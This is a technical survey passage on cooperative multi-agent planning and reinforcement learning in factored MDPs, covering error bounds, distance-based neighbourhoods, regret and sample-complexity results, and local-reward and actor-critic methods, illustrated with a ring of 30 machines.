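If other agents have only a small effect on an agent's next state, a planner can ignore that effect at first and bound the error afterwards. Sahabandu and colleagues do this with $\delta$, their measure of how far a system is from transition independence. They average each agent's transitions over the states and actions of the others to give each agent a small MDP over its own states. The agents then take turns solving their small MDPs while the others keep their policies fixed, using rewards averaged over the states where the others spend their time. The process stops when no agent can improve by more than a chosen fraction.

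The guarantee needs rewards with diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. In their robot experiment, a target that one robot visits earns 0.75, a second robot raises this to 0.94 and a third to 0.98. Extra help must also never reduce the reward, and the system's long-run behaviour must not depend on its starting state. If the agents stop only when nobody can improve at all, the theorem implies

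$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,J(\pi^*)-3\,R_{\max}\,\bar\lambda\,m\,\delta$$

where $J$ is the average reward per step, $\hat\pi$ the computed policies, $\pi^*$ the best local policies, $m$ the number of agents and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, with no reward below zero. The number $\bar\lambda$ measures how strongly long-run visit frequencies react to small changes in the transitions. The factor of one half is there because agents that take turns can get stuck at a local optimum.

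The subtracted term grows with team size. Since $\bar\lambda$ is always at least one half, the right side cannot be positive once $m\delta$ reaches one third. A team of 30 therefore needs a $\delta$ of about 0.01 or less for the right side to be positive. The ring of machines has a $\delta$ of 0.475, which is too large even for two machines.

In tests, the method earned far more than half of the exact optimum. It earned between 91 and 100 percent in the robot task, where crowding makes moves less reliable, and more than 99 percent in a patrolling task, where it took at most 31 percent of the exact solver's running time. For two robots on a 10 by 10 grid, it used 1.45 megabytes of memory, compared with 1.29 gigabytes for the exact method. However, it was slower than the exact method on the two smallest problems with two robots. The interaction was weak, at least in the patrolling task, where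 each unit's chance of arriving falls from 0.9 to 0.81 when two choose the same place. No test had more than five agents, because the exact optimum had to be computable, so the results do not show how the loss grows with the size of the team.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) generalizes the rewards in earlier work on diminishing returns by letting them depend on the set of all states that the agents visit over time. It still assumes that no agent affects another's transitions.

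### Neighbours that depend on position

Warehouse robots have few neighbours at any moment, but those neighbours keep changing, so a fixed graph suits them poorly. DeWeese and Qu (2024), in *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP*, define neighbours by distance instead. Each agent moves independently, by at most one unit per step. Two agents affect each other's rewards only within a distance $\mathcal R$, for example when they collide. Agents within a larger distance $\mathcal V$ can see each other and communicate. They also pass messages along chains, so each connected group of agents acts jointly, without knowing anything about agents outside the group.

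The speed limit gives each group some warning. Two agents in different groups are more than $\mathcal V$ apart and can approach each other by at most two units per step, so they cannot interact for the next

$$c=\Big\lfloor\frac{\mathcal V-\mathcal R}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

steps. If a group ignores all other agents, its forecast of its own rewards is therefore correct for $c$ steps, and discounting shrinks the errors that come later by at least $\gamma^{c+1}$. DeWeese and Qu use this to analyse three policies:

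| Policy | How a group acts | Bound on the loss, $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Amalgam | optimally, as if no other agents existed | $200\,\tilde r\gamma^{c+1}$ |
| Cutoff | optimally, as if agents that lose contact never interact again | $110\,\tilde r\gamma^{c+1}$ |
| First Step | takes the first action of the best plan for the next $c$ steps, then replans | $20\,\tilde r\gamma^{c+1}$ |

Here $\tilde r$ is the largest total reward or penalty in one step, and the loss is relative to a team that always sees everyone. DeWeese and Qu also construct a problem in which, at this discount factor, every policy of this kind that chooses actions from current positions loses at least $4.5\,\tilde r\gamma^{c+1}$. Better planning could therefore improve the First Step bound by at most a factor of about four.

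The loss shrinks exponentially with visibility, but only half as fast as the paper's summary result suggests. The summary gives the rate as $\gamma^{\mathcal V}$, but the theorems give $\gamma^{c+1}$, where $c$ grows by one only when visibility grows by two. To guarantee that the First Step policy loses at most 5 percent of the largest possible total reward, agents must see 70 units beyond the interaction distance at $\gamma=0.9$ and 142 units beyond it at $\gamma=0.95$.

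Much less can be enough in a particular problem. In one simulation, two agents approach the same target from 24 and 25 steps away. Reaching it earns 100, coming within 20 units of each other costs 500, and the best plan is for the farther agent to trail behind. This is how the Amalgam policy performed:

| Visibility | Discounted reward | Loss against the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.74 | 2.11 |
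| 35 | 8.26 | 0.59 |
| 45 | 8.85 | 0 |

With a visibility of 45, the agents still cannot see each other at the start, but they lose nothing. The bound for this case allows a loss of more than 25,000. The Cutoff policy earned −5.38 with a visibility of 25. In another simulation the order was reversed. Two agents earned rewards for staying together but could split up to collect a bonus. The best plan was to split and rejoin, which earned 497. The Amalgam agents split, never found each other again and earned 234. The Cutoff agents expected to lose contact for good if they split, so they stayed together and earned 400.

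Groups that forget cause a more basic problem, which DeWeese and Qu call penalty jittering. It can occur in a corridor of three cells, with a large reward on the left, a small one on the right and a heavy penalty for sharing a cell. One agent occupies the left cell. The other, in the right cell, cannot see that far, so it moves to the middle, heading for the large reward. There it sees the first agent and goes back, but then it forgets the first agent and sets out again, repeating the cycle forever.

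*Thinking Beyond Visibility* (DeWeese and Qu, 2025) adds memory. Each group plans over a larger "thinking radius" and uses past sightings to estimate where other agents are in the area it cannot see. If movement is deterministic and all the agents start in view of one another, the estimates are always right for a large enough radius, and the policy approaches the optimum of a team that sees everything. In 11 simulations, the version with memory did better than the Amalgam and Cutoff policies in most cases and stopped the jittering when the thinking radius was large enough. In some layouts, memory led to worse choices, and the worst-case guarantee has the same exponential rate as before.

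The 2025 paper also drops the assumption that agents move independently. Agents connected by a chain whose links are each at most $\mathcal R$ long can affect each other's movements, so a model can include collisions that block movement. The loss still shrinks as $\gamma^c$, but the constant factor grows with the number of agents.

Tree search can handle changing neighbours without such a theory, because it plans only from the current state. *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* lets the coordination graph depend on the state, linking only agents whose choices currently affect each other. In a simulated drone-delivery task, this method solved problems that were too large for other tree-search planners.

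Distance-based methods save less computation when the space is more crowded. Five agents with a visibility of 3 on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells have $10^{30}$ joint states, while all possible groups together have fewer than $10^{18}$ states. That is still far too many to list, and almost all of them belong to the group of five. In a simulation with eight agents, no group had more than three members, so solving the problem for three agents was enough to control all eight exactly. For 100 agents, DeWeese and Qu switched to a heuristic whenever a group became too large, which happened rarely. If all 100 agents had to pass through one doorway together, they would form a single group, and exact planning would again require their full joint state.

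## Does the structure still help when the transition probabilities must be learned?

The planning methods for the ring assume that the transition tables are known. If an operator knows which machines affect each other but not the probabilities, the agents have to estimate the tables from experience. The factored form then reduces both the data and the memory they need.

### One transition, thirty samples

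For the ring of 30 machines, the agents must estimate 240 probabilities instead of $2^{90}$. Each step of the ring also provides one observation for every machine's table. If machines 4 and 5 work and agent 5 does not reboot, the step adds an observation to the matching row of machine 5's table, whatever the other 28 machines do.

Suppose we want 95 percent confidence that all 240 estimates are within 0.05 of the true values. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average, 1,834 independent observations per row are enough. For 60 machines, 1,973 are enough, because this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of estimates. Identical machines that share one table can also pool their observations.

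The observations have to cover every row. With a simulator that can start from any joint state, the learner can choose what to observe. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization*, group tables that have no variables in common and estimate a whole group from the same simulated steps. Finding the grouping that needs the fewest samples is closely related to graph colouring. In the ring, the odd-numbered machines form one group and the even-numbered machines another, so 16 starting points cover all 240 rows. Eight are enough if all the odd machines start in the same state, all the even machines start in the same state, and the learner tries each of the four combinations once without reboots and once with every machine rebooted.

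Normal operation does not produce data for every row of the transition tables. Agents that reboot every failed machine never find out how often one would have recovered without a reboot. Learners therefore have to explore, sometimes taking actions that look worse to gain information.

### Guarantees for a known graph

Kearns and Koller's *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (1999) gives an algorithm that treats a table entry as known once it has enough observations. In its model, a variable that takes an unknown transition moves to an extra value and stays there. The algorithm plans twice in this model, once for reward and once for reaching an unknown entry. Kearns and Koller prove that one of the two plans must be useful, because either some policy that keeps to known entries is nearly optimal, or some policy has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown entry within a fixed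 number of steps.

The number of steps needed is polynomial in the number of table entries, but the polynomial is large. With constants left out, the proof requires about

$$\Big(\frac{T^2\,n\,v\,R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\Big)^4$$

observations per entry, where $T$ is the planning horizon, $n$ the number of variables, $v$ the number of values each can take, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward per step and $\varepsilon$ the allowed error. For the ring with a horizon of 20 and an error of 10 percent of $R_{\max}$, this is about $3\times10^{21}$, which is more than the ring's $10^{18}$ pairs of joint state and joint action.

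Later work measures regret, the total expected reward a learner loses over $T$ steps compared with an optimal policy. If regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Without structure, every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{SAT}$ on some MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions. For 30 machines with 30 agents, the average loss can therefore stay large for about $10^{18}$ steps, or 37 billion years at one step per second.

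Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, proved a much smaller bound for a known graph. They divide time into episodes of fixed length, after which the system restarts. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

$$\Psi\sum_{j}\sqrt{X_j\,S_j\,T}$$

where $X_j$ is the number of rows in variable $j$'s table, $S_j$ the number of values that variable can take, and $\Psi$ the largest difference in optimal value between two starting states. With episodes of 20 steps, $\Psi$ is about 27 in the ring, so the bound is about $3{,}200\sqrt T$, while the corresponding figure without structure is a billion times $\sqrt T$. With constants and logarithms included, the bound falls below the largest possible loss after tens of millions of steps, or a year or two at one step per second.

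This bound is for posterior sampling, which draws a model at random according to its probability given the data and follows that model's best policy for one episode. The bound holds on average over the models the learner initially considers possible. Osband and Van Roy's other algorithm plans for the most favourable model consistent with the data, which leads it to try poorly known actions. Its guarantee holds for every model with high probability, but it replaces $\Psi$ with a quantity that can be exponentially larger.

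*Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Tian, Qian and Sra, 2020) removed the factor $\sqrt{S_j}$ and reduced the dependence on episode length. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) improved Osband and Van Roy's bound by a factor of $\sqrt{nHS_j}$, where $H$ is the episode length. This factor is about 35 for the ring. But *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) proved that regret must grow exponentially with the number of variables in a table, whatever the algorithm, so large neighbourhoods require more data.

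These results bound the amount of data needed but not the computation. Kearns and Koller count each call to an assumed planner as a single step, and Osband and Van Roy also assume a planner. Tian and colleagues use value iteration over all joint states, which takes as long as planning without any structure. The complexity results for factored MDPs show that no planner can be efficient on every such model. The factored linear program cannot directly replace the assumed planner, because Kearns and Koller need a planner whose policy always earns at least a fixed fraction of the optimum, and the linear program does not guarantee this.

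### When the graph is unknown

Rosenberg and Mansour also gave the first regret guarantee for learners that have to find the graph. Their method uses an observation by Strehl and colleagues that once a table includes all the variables that matter, adding another should change the estimated probabilities only by chance. In the ring, suppose a candidate table for machine 5 leaves out machine 4. Adding machine 4 splits the estimated survival chance of a working machine 5 into 0.95 and 0.475, so with enough data the algorithm discards the candidate. It can keep a wrong candidate only if that candidate's predictions are close to those of the right one.

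There are exponentially many possible graphs, so Rosenberg and Mansour make the choice of tables part of the planner's actions. They add intermediate steps that look up the chosen variables, which keeps the enlarged model factored. One call to the planner then finds the most favourable combination.

Not knowing the graph raises the regret bound by a factor of $\binom{n}{m}\sqrt{L}$, where $n$ is the number of state and action variables, $m$ is the number of these variables in each table and $L$ is the number of rows. For the ring, $\binom{60}{3}=34{,}220$ and $L=8$, so the factor is about 97,000. Because the bound grows with $\sqrt T$, guaranteeing the same average loss takes about nine billion times as many steps. Whether the factor $\binom{n}{m}$ is necessary is an open problem.

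The experiments were more encouraging. On a SysAdmin ring of four servers, the algorithm ruled out the incorrect tables. Its regret was about the same as that of an algorithm that knew the graph, and far lower than that of one that ignored the structure. But four servers have only four possible sets of three, so the test is weak evidence of how well the algorithm would search through tens of thousands of sets.

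A real system may have no exact sparse graph. Lu and colleagues therefore allow approximate factorisations, which leave out weak links. In their wind-farm example, the model ignores the small effect of wind power on the electricity price. For rewards between 0 and 1, their theorem limits the additional error in the value function to

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta_R$$

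where $\Delta_P$ is the largest error in the probability of any joint next state and $\Delta_R$ the largest error in the reward. At a discount factor of 0.95, the multipliers are 380 and 20. Take the site-wide power cut again, with a probability of 0.01 per step. After all 30 machines reboot, the chance that they all work is 0.99, but a product of separate tables gives 0.74. The bound is then at least 95, although no value can exceed 20.

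The printed bound can also be too small. Suppose the state is 30 random bits that always contain an even number of ones after the first step, and a state with an even number of ones earns a reward of 1. A model that treats the bits as independent fair coins misestimates each joint state's probability by only $2^{-30}$, so the bound is practically zero. But the model gives such a state a value of 10.5, while the true value is 20. Measuring the error as a sum over all next states would avoid the problem.

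### One reward for the team or one for each agent

The amount of data needed also depends on whether agents observe their own rewards or only the team's. In 2005, Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with a one-step problem. Each of $n$ agents has two actions, one of which earns 1 and the other 0, and the learner sees only the average. That average can take $n+1$ values, so $m$ trials can produce at most $(n+1)^m$ different records and lead to at most that many policies. The right actions can form $2^n$ combinations. If $m$ is too small, the learner will do badly on some of them. To come within 0.05 of the optimum, it needs at least

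$$m\ \ge\ \frac{0.32\,n+\ln(1/4)}{\ln(n+1)}$$

trials, which is 22 for 400 agents. For 100,000 traffic lights with one trial per day, the formula gives about 2,800 days, although the paper's text speaks of the order of 100,000. If agents see their own rewards, one trial is enough, because every agent that earned 0 can switch to its other action.

Noise in the system also makes each agent's contribution harder to detect in the total. If all the machines in the ring work and no agent reboots, the number of other machines that work at the next step has a variance of 1.4 with 30 machines and 14 with 300. The effect of one agent's reboot on its own machine is the same in both cases, so detecting it in the total takes about ten times as many observations in the larger ring.

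Bagnell and Ng prove that with local rewards the number of trials needs to grow only with $\log n$. The proof requires a known graph, small neighbourhoods and an exploration policy that reaches every local combination of states and actions with at least some minimum probability. The guarantee is for the average reward per agent, so the team's total loss can still grow with $n$. The learner also has to find the best policy for the estimated model, so the planning problem remains.

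In one experiment, each of up to 400 independent agents had a right action that earned 1 with probability 0.8 and a wrong one that earned 1 with probability 0.2. A learner with local rewards needed far fewer samples than one that had to infer them from the total. Another experiment, on a SysAdmin ring, used REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. With the total reward, the number of samples needed grew roughly linearly with the number of agents. With neighbourhood rewards, it stayed about the same up to more than 100 agents, though this version is not guaranteed to find the best cooperative policy.

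### Learning local policies without a model

Actor-critic methods learn a policy without a separate planning step. In the scalable actor-critic method of Qu and colleagues, each agent chooses its action from its own state and keeps a value table, the critic, over its $k$-hop neighbourhood. The critic can leave out the other agents because their influence decays exponentially with distance. A three-hop table in the ring covers four machines and their actions, so it has 256 entries, compared with $2^{60}$ for the joint table.

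At every step, each agent receives its own reward $r_i$ and updates a running average $\hat\mu_i$ of its rewards. It then adjusts one table entry with step size $\alpha$:

$$\hat Q_i(z)\ \leftarrow\ (1-\alpha)\,\hat Q_i(z)+\alpha\big[r_i-\hat\mu_i+\hat Q_i(z')\big]$$

where $z$ stands for the states and actions in the neighbourhood and $z'$ for those one step later. Next, the agent adds up the current table values of all agents within $k$ hops, divides by $n$, and changes its policy parameters $\theta_i$ in proportion to this number. A high value makes the agent's latest action more likely in that state. The policy changes more slowly than the tables, so that the tables can keep up with it.

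The version for long-run average reward has the guarantee

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \|\nabla J(\theta(t))\|\ \le\ L\,\frac{c\,\rho^{k+1}}{1-\mu}$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $c$ and $\rho$ are the constants of the decay property, $L$ measures how strongly the policies react to their parameters, and $\mu<1$ measures how slowly the system forgets its starting state. Each additional hop thus shrinks the bound by a factor of $\rho$. A small gradient means that small changes to the policy hardly help, which is also true at a poor local optimum. The limit inferior guarantees only that the algorithm keeps returning to such policies, and the theorem gives no rate.

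The proof also assumes that every joint state and action has at least some fixed probability $\sigma$ under every policy. In the ring of 30, $\sigma$ can be at most $2^{-60}$. The assumption excludes the ring's best policy, which always reboots a failed machine, so the learner can only approach that policy.

Qu and colleagues tested the method on a 5 by 5 grid of wireless users who share access points at the corners of their areas. Packets expire after a deadline, and if two users send to the same access point at the same time, neither packet gets through. They compared the learned policy only with a version of ALOHA, a protocol in which users send at random with set probabilities. They used only $k=1$, so the experiment does not test how much larger neighbourhoods help.

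### Spreading credit over the graph

Tables are still too large for agents with many neighbours, so newer methods train neural networks as critics. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, defines a "diffusion value function" with one component per agent:

$$V_D(x)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Gamma^{t+1}R^t\ \Big|\ x^0=x\Big]$$

where $R^t$ is the list of all agents' rewards at step $t$. The matrix $\Gamma$ replaces the discount factor. Its entry for agents $i$ and $j$ is $\gamma$ divided by the number of agents that affect $j$, if $i$ is one of them, and 0 otherwise. Each agent counts as affecting itself.

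In the ring, agents 4 and 5 each get half the credit for machine 5's reward in the current step. For machine 5's reward one step later, agent 3 gets a quarter, agent 4 a half and agent 5 a quarter, all discounted. The credit for later rewards spreads further back around the ring. This division depends only on the links, so an agent with weak influence gets as much credit as one with strong influence. Agent 4 gets half the credit for machine 5's current reward although it cannot affect that reward.

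Each column of $\Gamma$ sums to $\gamma$, so the average of the components equals the team's discounted value. A new policy that raises some components and lowers none therefore raises the team's value. The theorem does not cover the more common case in which some components rise and others fall.

A graph neural network estimates the components. The experiments compare this critic with four alternatives that use the same kind of policy. On a task where firefighters contain fires that spread between adjacent houses, the average fire level was:

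| Critic | Average fire level (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| diffusion value function | 2.637 |
| rewards of the agent and the neighbours it affects | 2.713 |
| the agent's own reward | 2.964 |
| the team's total reward | 2.983 |
| no critic (REINFORCE) | 3.01 |

The diffusion critic's fire level was 12 percent lower than the team-reward critic's, but only 3 percent lower than the simple neighbourhood critic's. Counting the direct neighbours' rewards therefore accounted for nearly four fifths of the improvement over the team-reward critic.

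The other tasks were graph colouring and two problems of setting transmission power in wireless networks. Averaged over different penalties for sending messages, the method's reward was 2.2 in graph colouring, compared with 2.0 for REINFORCE. In the two wireless tasks it was 0.32 and 3.0, compared with 0.26 and 2.8. The policies also decided when to send messages, and outperformed policies that always or never sent them. In graph colouring, a policy trained on graphs of 5,000 nodes still outperformed the alternatives on graphs of 10,000.

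These comparisons rank the critics but do not show how close the policies are to the optimum. The method also needs a known, fixed graph, and it gives little weight to the rewards of distant agents, which can be a disadvantage in tasks that need long-range coordination.
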